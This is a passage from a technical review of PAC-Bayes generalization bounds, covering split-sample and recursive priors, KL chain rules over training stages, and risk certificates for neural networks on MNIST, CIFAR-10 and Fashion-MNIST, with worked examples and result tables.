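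Suppose n = 10,000, δ = 0.05, the two KL terms add up to 50 nats, and both the posterior and the reference predictors err on 20% of points. If V is 2%, the new bound is 23.3%, while the kl bound that combines the same two priors is 24.9%. If V is 20%, the new bound rises to 26.8%. The method therefore depends on training being stable enough that a predictor from half the data makes nearly the same errors as the final one. The V′ terms, which contribute 1.4 percentage points here, remain even when the two predictors agree on every point, but they do not grow with the KL terms.

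Mhammedi and colleagues compared their bound with Maurer's using logistic regression on eight UCI datasets, and theirs was tighter on six. On Adult, with 24,130 examples, their bound was 19.5% and Maurer's was 23.4%, while the test error was 16.8%. Their bound was looser on the two smallest datasets. On the one with 244 examples, it was 52.1% and Maurer's was 41.1%. The comparison does not isolate the benefit of excess losses, because Maurer's bound used a data-free prior. In further experiments, priors learned on each half of the data also substantially tightened the older bounds when training was stable.

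In classification, an excess loss can be −1, 0 or 1. *Split-kl and PAC-Bayes-split-kl Inequalities for Ternary Random Variables* (2022) explains that the binary kl is poorly suited to such values. One can rescale them to 0, ½ and 1, but the kl bound is then no tighter for a quantity that is nearly always ½ than for a fair coin flip, despite the quantity's low variance.

### Split-sample certificates for larger networks

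Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020) obtained the 2.79% certificate on MNIST in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*. They trained the prior's centre on part of the data by ordinary methods, then trained a Gaussian posterior on all the data to minimise a PAC-Bayes bound. The prior overfitted easily, so they trained it with dropout, which randomly switches off units.

Gradient descent is simpler with an explicit formula than with the numerically inverted kl bound. Writing K for the complexity term, they used the looser bound

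R(Q) ≤ ( √(r(Q) + K/2) + √(K/2) )²,

which is tighter than the square-root form when it gives a value below 25%. They also replaced the error rate with a bounded version of cross-entropy, a smooth loss that penalises low probabilities for the correct label. The error rate changes only in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. After training, they computed the certificate for the actual error rate with the kl form. The average over the posterior has no exact formula either, so they estimated it from 150,000 randomly drawn networks and allowed for the sampling error. The certificates hold with probability 96.5%.

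| Data and network | Share for prior | KL term per point in the bound | Certificate | Test error | Test error of prior's centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 0 | 0.138 | 31.6% | 9.2% | 87.9% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 50% | 0.0010 | 2.8% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0 | 0.104 | 21.7% | 5.1% | 94.8% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 50% | 0.0001 | 1.6% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
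| CIFAR-10, 9 layers | 50% | 0.0089 | 30.3% | 24.5% | 25.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers | 70% | 0.0026 | 25.0% | 21.4% | 21.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | 50% | 0.0053 | 21.7% | 16.7% | 16.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | 70% | 0.0028 | 18.1% | 14.6% | 14.9% |

The first row is consistent with the 30.3% that Dziugaite and colleagues found for the same architecture. A 2019 preprint by Rivasplata, Tankasali and Szepesvári reported a bound of 2.3% from random initial weights, but Dziugaite and colleagues could not reproduce it, even after corresponding with its authors.

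A prior trained on half of the MNIST data was already so good that the posterior hardly moved from it and had the same test error as the prior's centre. Half was not enough for CIFAR-10. Raising the share to 70% reduced the images left for the bound from 25,000 to 15,000, but it tightened the certificate by lowering both the prior's error and the KL term per point. The largest network, with about 13 million parameters, had a tighter certificate than the 9-layer network, with about 6 million. The number of parameters matters little for the KL term if the posterior stays close to the prior.

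A training objective that lets the posterior move further from the prior can improve accuracy but loosen the certificate. For the 9-layer network with an even split, one such objective reduced the test error from 25.2% for the prior's centre to 23.1% for the posterior, but gave a certificate of 37.3%. The square-root form kept the posterior closer to the prior. For the 15-layer network with 70% of the data in the prior, it gave a test error of 14.8% and a certificate of 16.7%, the best in the CIFAR-10 experiments.

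Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues chose their training settings by comparing certificates, but did not add the union-bound penalty, which they considered negligible. Correcting for the 210 combinations of settings in their grid that affect the prior would add 5.3 nats, or about 0.0002 to the complexity term with 30,000 points in the bound. This would raise the 1.6% certificate by about a tenth of a percentage point.

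In *Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021) tried giving the prior different shares of the data on six datasets and concluded that the best share may depend on the dataset. They also had promising results from setting aside a small part of the prior's data to validate the prior.

### Better training objectives since 2021

Clerico and colleagues later improved the training of the posterior by removing the need for a substitute loss. If the weights in the last layer are Gaussian, the network's outputs are also Gaussian once the values in the hidden layers are fixed. The probability of an error then changes smoothly with the means and variances of the weights, so gradient descent can minimise a bound on the error rate itself. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this method outperformed the standard training methods of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues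 in every experiment, with both data-free and split-sample priors.

García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, concentrated on data-free priors. They argued that on CIFAR-10, a split-sample prior amounts to an ordinary split into training and test data, since the posterior barely moves. One of their new formulas is

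R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + K + √(2·r(Q)·K).

For the earlier classifier with a kl certificate of 10.7%, this gives 11.6%, compared with 12.1% from the formula that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used for training. They also derived the exact gradient of the kl bound, so training no longer needs a looser formula. To target the error rate, they multiplied the cross-entropy by a running estimate of the ratio between the two losses. This ratio was nearly constant in their experiments.

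On MNIST, these changes did not improve on the earlier data-free result. The best certificate for the fully connected network was 31.5%, essentially the same as the 31.6% in the table. Three training objectives reached this value once García-Pérez and colleagues tuned the weight on the KL term.

The improvement was clearer on CIFAR-10. A four-layer network with 9,946 parameters had a certificate of 73.8%, compared with 84.1% for the older objective with the same correction for the error rate. For a five-layer network with 12,266 parameters, only the exact gradient gave a certificate better than random guessing, at 75.6%. The preprint describes these as the first non-vacuous bounds for neural networks on CIFAR-10, although split-sample bounds already existed. The published version, García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernandez and Shawe-Taylor (2026), in *Advances in PAC-Bayesian certification of deep neural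 networks*, limits the claim to bounds on the error rate that do not use data-dependent priors. The data-free method failed with larger networks because training left the posterior at the prior, which gave a KL term of 0 and a vacuous bound.

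## How the KL term adds up over a chain of training stages (2019–2026)

With a split-sample prior, the first training stage produces the prior and the second produces the posterior. Longer pipelines add more stages, each starting from the output of the one before. Each stage has its own KL term, and under certain conditions adding these terms gives a valid bound on the final predictor.

### The chain rule

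A pipeline with T stages produces outputs w₁, …, w_T, where w_T is the final predictor. Stage t draws w_t from a distribution Q_t, which may depend on the earlier outputs and on the whole sample. Each stage also has a prior P_t, which may depend on the earlier outputs. The product of the Q_t is a posterior Q over whole paths (w₁, …, w_T), and the product of the P_t is a prior P over the same paths.

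The logarithm of a ratio of products is a sum of logarithms, so for any path

ln( Q(path)/P(path) ) = sum over t of ln( Q_t(w_t)/P_t(w_t) ).

Now average over paths drawn from Q. For each t, average over w_t first, with the earlier outputs held fixed. This gives the KL term of stage t. Then average over the earlier outputs:

KL(Q||P) = sum over t of the average of KL(Q_t||P_t).

The classical theorem applies to paths as well as to predictors if the loss of a path is the loss of its last output. So when P does not depend on the sample, the complexity term for the final predictor is the sum of the stage KL terms plus ln(2√n/δ), all divided by n, even if every stage trains on all n points.

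The KL term of the final output alone is never larger than this sum. Applied in the opposite order, drawing w_T first and then the earlier outputs given w_T, the chain rule splits the KL term of the path into the KL term of w_T plus an average of further KL terms, none of which is negative. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD via Data-Dependent Estimates* (Negrea, Haghifam and colleagues, 2019) notes that the sum can be loose, particularly when the path cannot be inferred from its endpoint. The paper uses the sum anyway because each step has a simple formula and the final distribution usually does not.

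The sum averages over every path the pipeline might have taken, but someone who trains once sees only one. A bound for a single draw avoids this difficulty. In the form that *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* uses, with losses between 0 and 1 and a λ fixed in advance, a predictor w drawn once from Q satisfies

R(w) ≤ r(w) + [ ln( Q(w)/P(w) ) + ln(1/δ) ]/λ + λ/8n

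with probability at least 1 − δ over both the sample and the draw. For a pipeline, the log ratio is the sum of the stage log ratios along the path that training actually took.

### When one stage chooses the method for the next

A stage can output something other than network weights. The first stage might choose an architecture, an optimiser or a complete training procedure from a list in which option j has prior probability p(j). If it picks a single option j, its KL term is ln(1/p(j)), and the second stage, with prior P_j, adds KL(Q||P_j). The union bound for choosing among priors fixed in advance gives the same total, so it is a two-stage chain.

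The chain rule also covers a first stage that chooses at random. Catoni used this structure in 2007, with one posterior over models and another over the predictors within each model. Suppose the first stage narrows 1,000 equally weighted procedures to 100 and draws one of them uniformly. Its KL term is ln 10, or 2.3 nats, compared with 6.9 nats if it had narrowed them to one. If half of the 100 procedures lead to a second-stage KL term of 100 nats and half to 300, the second stage contributes 200 nats on average, and the total is 202.3.

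Nobody has to list the later methods in advance. The first output, w₁, could be a network that generates the centre of the second prior, P₂, as long as the rule that turns w₁ into P₂ is fixed before the sample arrives.

### What a stage's prior may depend on

A joint prior is valid if someone could simulate it without the sample, by drawing w₁ from P₁, using w₁ to form P₂, drawing w₂ from P₂, and so on. Each stage's prior can therefore be centred on the previous stage's output. This adds no extra penalty, because the KL terms of the earlier stages already account for how those outputs depend on the data.

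A prior computed directly from earlier data fails the test, even if an earlier stage trained on the same data. If the first stage outputs the lookup table that memorises 1,000 coin-flip labels, its KL term is 693 nats. A second prior concentrated on that table adds no further KL, and the certificate is a correct 50.4%. But if the first stage outputs nothing and the second prior is built by copying the labels from the sample, both KL terms are 0 and the formula gives a false certificate of 0.71%.

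Anything from an earlier run that affects a later prior must therefore count as part of that run's output. This includes a learning rate chosen on validation data, the averages used to rescale inputs, and the choice of saved network to continue from. If a stage draws its weights from a Gaussian, the next prior can use the drawn weights but not the Gaussian's centre, which contains more information about the sample.

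Someone who wants a prior based directly on earlier data has two main options. One is to leave those points out of the bound, as a split-sample prior does. The other is a martingale argument, which keeps all the points but bounds an average over the sequence of predictors. (For private training runs, max-information penalties can take the place of the missing KL terms.)

### Ten steps of 50 nats

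Suppose that each of ten stages shifts the weights by 10 units in the same direction and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every weight. The prior for each stage adds noise with the same distribution to the previous stage's output but leaves out the shift, so the joint prior is a random walk from the starting weights. Each stage then has a KL term of 10²/2, or 50 nats, and the whole path has a KL term of 500 nats.

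If a fixed prior with the variance of one step is centred on the starting weights, and a posterior with the same variance is centred on the final weights, 100 units away, the KL term is 100²/2, or 5,000 nats. With n = 60,000, δ = 0.05 and a training error of 2%, the certificate is 4.4% for the random-walk prior and 13.4% for the fixed one.

The random walk does better because it is wider. After ten steps, the noise in both the prior and the posterior has a variance of 10, so the KL term of the final output is 100²/(2·10), again 500 nats. A single stage with a variance of 10 would give the same result. The drawback is that the noise in the final weights has a standard deviation about 3.2 times as large, which may raise the training error that this comparison holds fixed.

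In this example, the path and the final output have the same KL term only because all ten steps go in the same direction. If the steps were at right angles to one another, the path's KL term would still be 500 nats, but the final output's would be only 50. If training took five steps forward and five back, the final output's KL term would be 0.

Suppose we put a narrow Gaussian around the weights at the end of every stage. The sum of the KL terms between successive Gaussians is not a valid KL term for the final predictor, because the KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. With a standard deviation of 1 and ten equal steps in one direction, each term is 50 nats and the sum is 500, but the KL term between the last Gaussian and the first is 5,000 nats. For Gaussians of equal width, the KL term grows with the square of the distance between them, so ten such steps have 100 times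 the KL term of one.

The shortcut leaves out part of the KL given by the chain rule. A valid stage prior has to be centred on the weights drawn at the previous stage, not on the centre of the previous Gaussian. To end with a narrow Gaussian, each stage after the first must undo the noise in the previous draw, which adds an average of d/2 nats for a model with d weights. Over the nine later stages, this raises the total only from 500 to 504.5 nats for a model with one weight, but adds 4.5 million nats for a model with a million. Widening the stage priors reduces the extra term to about 0.35d nats per stage, which is still far too much for a large network.

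### All the points or only the last batch

Suppose a sample of n points is split into T batches, with n_t points in batch t, and each stage trains on a new batch. Let KL_t be the KL term of stage t. With a data-free prior over paths, the bound divides the sum of all the KL terms by n. With a prior taken from the previous stage's output and conditioned on the earlier batches, the bound contains only KL_T, but it divides by n_T and uses only the last batch for the empirical risk.

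The two are easy to compare because

(KL_1 + … + KL_T)/n = sum over t of (n_t/n)·(KL_t/n_t).

The KL part of the path's complexity term equals the average of the stage ratios KL_t/n_t, weighted by batch size. Ignoring the logarithmic terms and any difference in empirical risk, using only the last batch gives a tighter bound exactly when the last ratio is below this average.

In the table, n = 60,000, δ = 0.05, the training error is 2%, and the KL terms always add up to 500 nats.

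| Batches | KL terms (nats) | Certificate from all stages | Certificate from the last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten of 6,000 | 50 each | 4.4% | 4.6% |
| Ten of 6,000 | 410, then 10 each | 4.4% | 3.3% |
| 59,000, then 1,000 | 450, then 50 | 4.4% | 10.7% |

In the first row, the KL ratios are equal, and the path has the tighter bound because it divides the logarithmic term by ten times as many points. In the second, most of the learning happens in the first stage, so it is better to leave that stage out. In the third, the last stage changes the network substantially using only 1,000 points.

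One can also leave out only some of the early stages, using their batches as data for the prior and applying the path bound to the remaining stages. A union bound over the ten possible starting stages adds ln 10, or 2.3 nats. In the second row, leaving out just the first stage gives 90 nats over 54,000 points and a certificate of 3.0%, which is better than leaving out none or all of the early stages.

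For neural networks, the first stage usually has by far the largest ratio. In the MNIST experiments of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, learning the prior on half the data made the KL term per point more than 100 times smaller. Discarding the earlier batches also helps with large models, because the prior can then use anything computed from those batches, including the exact centre of the previous Gaussian, which avoids the extra d/2 nats. But discarding them loses the evidence about the prior's own risk that the recursive bound of Wu and colleagues recovers.

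### The same Gibbs posterior with two different bounds

Gibbs posteriors make the comparison exact, because dividing λ between two stages in proportion to their data leaves the final distribution unchanged. Let Z be the average of exp(−λr) over the base prior, and let A = −(ln Z)/λ. For the Gibbs posterior, A equals the average empirical risk plus the KL term divided by λ. Substituting the Gibbs posterior into the single-draw bound gives

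R(w) ≤ A + ln(1/δ)/λ + λ/8n.

For two stages, with λ₁ = λm/n on the first m points and λ₂ = λ(n−m)/n on the rest, define Z₁ and A₁ for the first stage in the same way, and Z₂ and A₂ for the second, which starts from the first stage's output. Writing out the averages shows that Z = Z₁·Z₂, and therefore

A = (m/n)·A₁ + ((n−m)/n)·A₂.

The one-stage bound again contains the weighted average of A₁ and A₂, while the two-stage bound contains only A₂. The last term is the same in both, because λ₂/(n−m) equals λ/n. The confidence term rises from ln(1/δ)/λ to ln(1/δ)/λ₂. The two-stage bound is therefore smaller exactly when A₁ exceeds A₂ by more than ln(1/δ)/λ₂. With n = 60,000, an even split, λ = 6,000 and δ = 0.05, the difference must exceed 0.1 percentage points.

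*PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control* tests the two-stage method in a simulation where two robots must pass through a narrow valley without colliding. The controllers were neural networks with about 900 parameters, the cost was scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and each data point was a random disturbance of the robots' starting state. With one stage, the bounds were above 1 for samples of up to 128 points. With two stages, they were below 1 even for a sample of four, and the cost on test data stayed below the bound in every case.

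Part of this improvement probably comes from the second stage's smaller λ, which would tighten the computable bound even if the prior were no better. Nobody can compute Z exactly for these controllers, so the experiment used an estimate from random draws plus an allowance for error, which increases steeply with λ. For four data points, the recommended λ is 8.6. With a million draws and δ = 0.1, the allowance is 0.67 at that λ but only 0.02 at half of it.

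### Treating every gradient step as a stage

SGLD, the noisy gradient descent that Dziugaite and Roy used for their private priors, is a chain with thousands of short stages. Each step moves the weights by −η·g, where g is the gradient on a batch and η is the learning rate, and then adds Gaussian noise with variance 2η/β, where β is the inverse temperature. Let the prior for this step have the same noise but use a forecast g′ in place of g. The formula for Gaussians of equal width gives the step a KL term of

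βη·‖g − g′‖²/4.

A prior that predicts no movement has g′ = 0, so the KL term depends on the squared length of the gradient. With η = 0.01, β = 10,000 and gradients of length 1, each step adds 25 nats, and 1,000 steps add 25,000. If the prior instead predicts each gradient with a squared error of 0.001, the total falls to 25 nats.

Negrea and colleagues forecast the gradients using a prior that depended on m of the n examples, chosen at random. For the examples in a batch that were among those m, the forecast used their actual gradients. For the others, it used the average gradient of all m examples. Across several datasets and network architectures, the squared error of the forecasts was between 100 and 10,000 times smaller than the squared length of the gradients.

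Because this prior uses m examples directly, only the other n − m count in the bound. The best choice was m = n − 1, which leaves one example. The forecast is then exact at every step whose batch does not contain that example. With batches of 100 from a sample of 60,000, it can be wrong at only one step in 600 on average. But the KL terms have to be very small, because the bound divides their total by the number of remaining examples, which is one. For losses between 0 and 1, a total of 0.02 nats limits the expected gap between risk and empirical risk to 10 percentage points. Averaging over the choice of the omitted example extends the result to the empirical risk on the whole sample.

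These bounds stayed non-vacuous for many more passes through the data than an earlier bound based on gradient lengths. But they limit the average gap over all possible samples, so they don't certify the network trained on one particular sample. They are also tightest when the learning rate and inverse temperature are small, and Negrea and colleagues acknowledge that it is then difficult to reach a very low training error. *Towards Auto-Regressive Next-Token Prediction* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses stochastic differential equations, which describe noisy training in continuous time, to derive optimisation-dependent PAC-Bayes bounds for language models.

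Häusner, Rudzusika and colleagues (2026), in *Learning inexact alternating minimization for convex problems with quadratic coupling*, use a chain whose stages are whole networks. Their method speeds up an algorithm that solves for two groups of unknowns in turn. At each iteration, a new pair of small networks replaces the slow calculations, and training starts from the weights of the previous pair. The prior is a random walk from the initial weights. If θ_k denotes the trained weights at iteration k and s the standard deviation of the noise, the KL term is

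( ‖θ₁ − θ₀‖² + … + ‖θ_K − θ_{K−1}‖² ) / 2s².

The KL term measures how far the weights drift from one iteration to the next, and starting each pair from the previous one helps keep it small. The chain rule suits this case because the finished algorithm uses every network on the path. Reusing the last pair for further iterations adds nothing to the KL term.

Häusner and colleagues tested the method on reconstructing medical scans and filling in missing entries of matrices. It was fast, but the bound on how far the final answer is from the best one was vacuous in both cases, even when they replaced some unknown constants with estimates. An intermediate bound, on the accumulated errors of the networks, was informative for the matrices, where each iteration had only 101 parameters to learn, but not for the scans.

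### Adding successive KL terms to certify an average

The sum of KL terms between successive Gaussians does have a valid use. Haddouche and Guedj (2022), in *Online PAC-Bayes Learning*, consider data that arrive one point at a time. The prior P_i for point i may depend on all the earlier points in any way, and the posterior Q_i may depend on the entire sample. For losses between 0 and 1 and a λ fixed in advance, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

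sum of risks ≤ sum of losses + [ sum of KL(Q_i||P_i) + ln(1/δ) ]/λ + λn/2.

The i-th loss is the average loss of Q_i on point i, and the i-th risk is the expected value of that loss over fresh draws of point i, given the earlier points.

The proof uses a martingale argument. Once the first i − 1 points are known, P_i is fixed and point i is still random, so the exchange of averages used in the classical proof is valid for this one point. This exchange gives a factor whose average, given the earlier points, is at most 1. Averaging the product of the n factors over the last point first, then over the one before it, and so on, shows that the product also has an average of at most 1. Markov's inequality then gives the bound. The points do not have to be independent.

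If every posterior equals its prior, all the KL terms are 0. Each predictor is then tested on the next data point before training on it, and the average risk exceeds the average loss by at most √(2 ln(1/δ)/n). This bound is 1.0 percentage point for n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05, whatever the size of the network.

The certificate bounds the average error of the 60,000 predictors, not the error of the last one. With independent data, it also bounds the expected error of picking one of them at random for each new input. If a learner errs half the time on the first 30,000 points and 2% of the time on the rest, the certificate is about 27%, even though the later predictors are much better. The average can also hide a bad final predictor, since one that is always wrong would raise it by less than 0.002 percentage points. Wu and colleagues make a similar criticism of later work by Haddouche and Guedj,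 where the confidence comes mainly from aggregating many posteriors, all of which have to be constructed and stored.

The same argument works with batches. In the example with ten narrow Gaussians, the sum of 500 nats is a valid penalty for the average risk of the ten predictors, weighted by batch size. The last predictor alone still has a KL term of 5,000 nats relative to the first prior. *Forgetting, Ignorance or Myopia* (2024) applies the online bound in this way to a sequence of tasks and sums the results.

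Haddouche and Guedj also derive a training rule from their bound, which multiplies the current distribution by exp(−λ·loss) for each new point. After n points, this gives the same Gibbs posterior as training on the whole sample, so the equivalence between one and two stages extends to n stages. Certifying that final posterior still requires a bound that applies to it specifically. *Online-to-PAC Conversions* (2023) obtains one from the theory of online learning, but its KL term measures the divergence of the final output from the fixed starting prior. *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) uses martingale arguments to make a bound hold at every sample size simultaneously, so one can check it after each batch and stop at any time. According to Wu and colleagues, this line of work updates the posterior but keeps the prior fixed.

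### The prior before the first stage

Every chain starts with a prior that no earlier stage supplied. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) argue in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that experience alone can't replace it, writing that "without an explicit nonuniform bias at the outset, we can never learn one." They imagine a population of creatures, each born with a function that turns any whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. Each day brings one number, and a creature survives only if its function returns that number unchanged. After the numbers 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors handle those three correctly. But if the original population contained every possible function equally often, only one survivor in 19 will pass the test on a new number, which is no better than chance.

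Suppose there are 19 possible labels, inputs never repeat, and the first prior is uniform over all functions. Fitting each point then adds ln 19, or 2.94 nats, to the KL term in every stage. Since all the stage ratios are equal, both ways of counting stages give a certificate of at least 1 − 1/19, or 94.7%, the error rate of random guessing. If the first prior instead gives the true function a weight of one in a million, the total KL is 13.8 nats for any number of points, and 1,000 points give a certificate of 2.1%.

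Ebtekar and colleagues extend the argument from data points to whole tasks. If every sequence of tasks is equally likely, learning any number of them perfectly gives no information about the next. They propose starting with a bias towards short computer programs that can use any information already available.

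## Recursive PAC-Bayes: keeping the evidence from earlier stages (2024–2026)

A split-sample certificate does not account for how much data went into the prior. Suppose a predictor errs on 2% of the last 1,000 points and the last stage leaves it unchanged. With δ = 0.05, the certificate is 4.2% whether the prior came from 59 points or 59,000. Seldin calls this a "leaky processing pipeline" because the evidence about the prior is lost each time a posterior replaces it. Wu and colleagues designed the recursive bound they published in 2024 to keep that evidence.

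### Splitting the posterior's risk in two

The method starts from an identity. For a prior P, a posterior Q and any number γ between 0 and 1,

R(Q) = [ R(Q) − γ·R(P) ] + γ·R(P).

The bracketed term is an average excess loss over a scaled-down version of the prior's loss. The remaining term contains the prior's risk, R(P), which, like R(Q), is the average risk of a distribution over predictors. If P was learned on S1, it is a posterior relative to some data-free prior P₀, so the PAC-Bayes-kl bound limits R(P), with KL(P||P₀) as its KL term and all n points in the denominator. The excess loss needs a separate bound, computed on S2 with P as the prior.

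The earlier excess-loss method of Mhammedi and colleagues also used a reference predictor learned on part of the data, but it could evaluate that predictor only on the other part. In Recursive PAC-Bayes, the reference is the prior itself, and the data used to train it also contribute to its bound.

The same step can be applied to P, and so on back to the start. Divide the sample into batches S_1, …, S_T and let Q_0 be a data-free prior. Stage t starts from Q_{t−1} and uses S_t to produce Q_t. Let B_1 be an ordinary PAC-Bayes bound on R(Q_1), and let E_t be an upper bound on R(Q_t) − γ_t·R(Q_{t−1}). Then

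B_t = E_t + γ_t·B_{t−1}

is a bound on R(Q_t). The proof is an induction. If each of the T separate bounds fails with probability at most δ/T, they all hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. In that case R(Q_1) is at most B_1, which gives the bound on R(Q_2), and so on to R(Q_T). The intermediate predictors get valid certificates as well.

### Which data each stage may use

With three batches, the rules are as follows.

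| Distribution | Data it may depend on | Data in its bound |
|---|---|---|
| Q_1 | S_1 | S_1, S_2, S_3 |
| Q_2 | S_1, S_2 | S_2, S_3 |
| Q_3 | S_1, S_2, S_3 | S_3 |

Stage 2 uses S_2 both to train and to evaluate Q_2. This is valid because only the prior, Q_1, has to be independent of S_2 and S_3. Q_2 is independent of S_3, so it can be the prior for stage 3. The coefficient γ_t may depend on the batches before S_t.

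Despite this double use, a lookup table that memorises coin-flip labels still gets a valid certificate. Suppose stage 1 memorises 500 of 1,000 labels and guesses the rest. Its error on the whole sample is 25%, because the memorised half contributes no errors. But memorising the labels adds 347 nats to the KL term, and the resulting certificate is 66%, above the true risk of 50%.

Training can also use the number of evaluation points without using the points themselves. When Wu and colleagues trained Q_t, they measured its losses on S_t alone but divided the KL term by the number of points that the final bound would count. In a run with eight stages, the first stage trained on 469 images with a denominator of 60,000. The large denominator reduces the penalty for moving away from the prior, but it also allows more overfitting to the small batch. The certificate is valid whichever denominator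 training uses, and Seldin notes that the data determine which one gives the tighter bound. In practice the larger one usually does better because the bounds are conservative.

### Bounding the excess loss

To estimate the excess loss, the method draws one predictor from Q_{t−1} for each data point and stores it with that point's input and label. It then compares the new predictor's loss on the point with the old predictor's. With γ = ½, this comparison has four possible results.

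| New predictor | Old predictor | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | −½ |
| Right | Right | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | ½ |
| Wrong | Right | 1 |

The ordinary kl bound uses only the average of these values, so it gains nothing from the low variance when the two predictors usually agree.

The *split-kl inequality* avoids this by splitting the excess loss into binary variables. The excess loss equals −½ plus ½ for each of the thresholds 0, ½ and 1 that it reaches. The binary kl is tight for each threshold separately, so the method bounds the probability of reaching each one and combines the three bounds using the same formula. Wu and Seldin did this in 2022 for quantities with three possible values, and the 2024 paper extended it to any finite number of values.

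Suppose the old and new predictors each err on 10% of the points, and both err on the same 6%. The excess loss reaches the three thresholds on 96%, 10% and 4% of the points, so its average is −50% + ½·(96% + 10% + 4%) = 5%. With a complexity term of 0.001, the upper limits on the three rates are 96.8%, 11.4% and 4.9%, which limit the excess loss to 6.6%. The ordinary kl bound with the same complexity term gives 8.3%.

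For classification errors, the split-kl bound has a simple general form. Let r⁺ be the upper limit on the new predictor's error rate, u⁺ the upper limit on the share of points where only the new predictor errs, and v⁻ the lower limit on the share where only the old one errs. Then

E_t = (1 − γ_t)·r⁺ + γ_t·( u⁺ − v⁻ ).

The method bounds a fraction 1 − γ of the risk using only the newer data. For the remaining fraction γ, it bounds only the change in risk from the old predictor.

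### How the KL terms add up

Substituting each bound into the next gives

B_T = E_T + γ_T·E_{T−1} + γ_T·γ_{T−1}·E_{T−2} + … + γ_T·…·γ_2·B_1.

Each stage has its own KL term, KL(Q_t||Q_{t−1}), divided by the number of points from S_t onward. The coefficients of all later stages scale down the resulting bound. With γ = ½ and eight stages, the last excess bound has weight 1, the one before it has weight ½, and B_1 has weight 1/128.

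An early stage can therefore have a large KL term and still add little to the final bound. In the eight-stage MNIST run described below, the KL term was about 540 nats in the first stage and about 18 in the last. Dividing each KL term by the number of points in its bound and multiplying by the stage's weight gives 0.00007 for the first stage and 0.0006 for the last. These figures only indicate relative size, because each KL term passes through a kl inversion before the bounds are added, and the inversion gives a small complexity term a more than proportional effect.

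The KL terms here compare each distribution directly with the previous one. The chain rule does not allow this for narrow Gaussians, but the recursion does, because each stage's bound excludes the batches used to shape its prior.

Dividing δ among the stages and the three rates loosens the bound slightly. The logarithmic term is ln(2T√n/δ) for the first stage and ln(6T√N/δ) for a later stage whose bound uses N points. For the last of eight stages, this term is larger than in the ordinary bound by ln 24, or 3.2 nats. When N is 30,000, the difference adds about 0.0001 to the complexity term.

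Repeated estimation adds more margins of error. Each stage after the first needs bounds on three rates, each with its own margin, and also carries over a share of the margin from the previous stage's bound. For neural networks, one must also estimate the average over each distribution from random draws and allow for the sampling error.

Wu and colleagues set every coefficient γ_t to ½. They point out that tuning γ_t on the data from stage t onward would bias the estimate of the excess loss, but that one can try a list of values and add a union bound. A stage improves the certificate only if its excess bound E_t is below (1 − γ_t)·B_{t−1}, which is half the previous certificate when γ_t = ½.

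### The experiments on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST

Wu and colleagues trained a fully connected network with three hidden layers on MNIST and a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, using 60,000 training images from each dataset. They compared the recursion with a data-free prior, a split-sample prior, and a split-sample prior combined with the excess-loss method. The two split-sample methods used half the images for the prior and half for the bound. All priors and posteriors were Gaussian.

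The recursion used a geometric split, in which the last stage received half the data, the stage before it a quarter, and so on, with the two earliest batches equal in size. A small early batch is enough to move a poor prior to a better region, and at least 30,000 images remain for every bound. The results are averages over five runs, and the certificates hold with probability 96.5%.

| Method | MNIST test error | MNIST certificate | Fashion test error | Fashion certificate |
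|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-free prior | 33.5% | 45.7% | 38.4% | 46.4% |
| Split-sample prior | 37.1% | 40.8% | 41.3% | 44.0% |
| Split-sample prior with excess loss | 15.1% | 19.2% | 28.5% | 34.2% |
| Recursive, 2 stages | 13.9% | 32.1% | 26.6% | 40.4% |
| Recursive, 4 stages | 10.9% | 20.3% | 21.3% | 29.3% |
| Recursive, 6 stages | 10.1% | 16.6% | 19.8% | 25.5% |
| Recursive, 8 stages | 9.7% | 15.8% | 19.2% | 24.2% |

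With two stages, the recursion had a lower test error than the excess-loss method but a much looser certificate. It needed six stages on MNIST and four on Fashion-MNIST to produce a tighter certificate than the excess-loss method. Each row is a separate training run, so the eight-stage result was not produced by continuing the six-stage run.

The next table follows the eight-stage MNIST run. The KL term is per point in the bound, and the excess bound is E_t.

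| Stage | New images | Images in the bound | KL per point (nats) | Excess bound | Certificate | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 469 | 60,000 | 0.009 | none | 61.2% | 53.2% |
| 2 | 469 | 59,531 | 0.031 | 11.4% | 42.1% | 21.5% |
| 3 | 937 | 59,062 | 0.013 | 12.5% | 33.6% | 14.6% |
| 4 | 1,875 | 58,125 | 0.005 | 9.9% | 26.7% | 12.0% |
| 5 | 3,750 | 56,250 | 0.002 | 8.3% | 21.7% | 11.1% |
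| 6 | 7,500 | 52,500 | 0.001 | 7.6% | 18.5% | 10.4% |
| 7 | 15,000 | 45,000 | 0.0008 | 7.3% | 16.6% | 9.9% |
| 8 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 0.0006 | 7.4% | 15.8% | 9.7% |

After four stages and 3,750 images, the test error was 12.0%, and the other 56,250 images lowered it by only 2.3 points. The certificate fell by 10.9 points over those later stages, mainly because each new stage halves the weight of the loose early bounds. The first certificate of 61.2% contributes only half a percentage point to the final one, while the last two excess bounds contribute 11.1 points.

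The benefit of the halving has a limit. If the excess bound stayed at 7.4% and γ at ½, more stages would bring the certificate closer to 14.8%, twice the excess bound, but never below it. On Fashion-MNIST, the same calculation gives a limit of 23.4%, close to the 24.2% reached after eight stages.

### When the earlier evidence tightens the certificate

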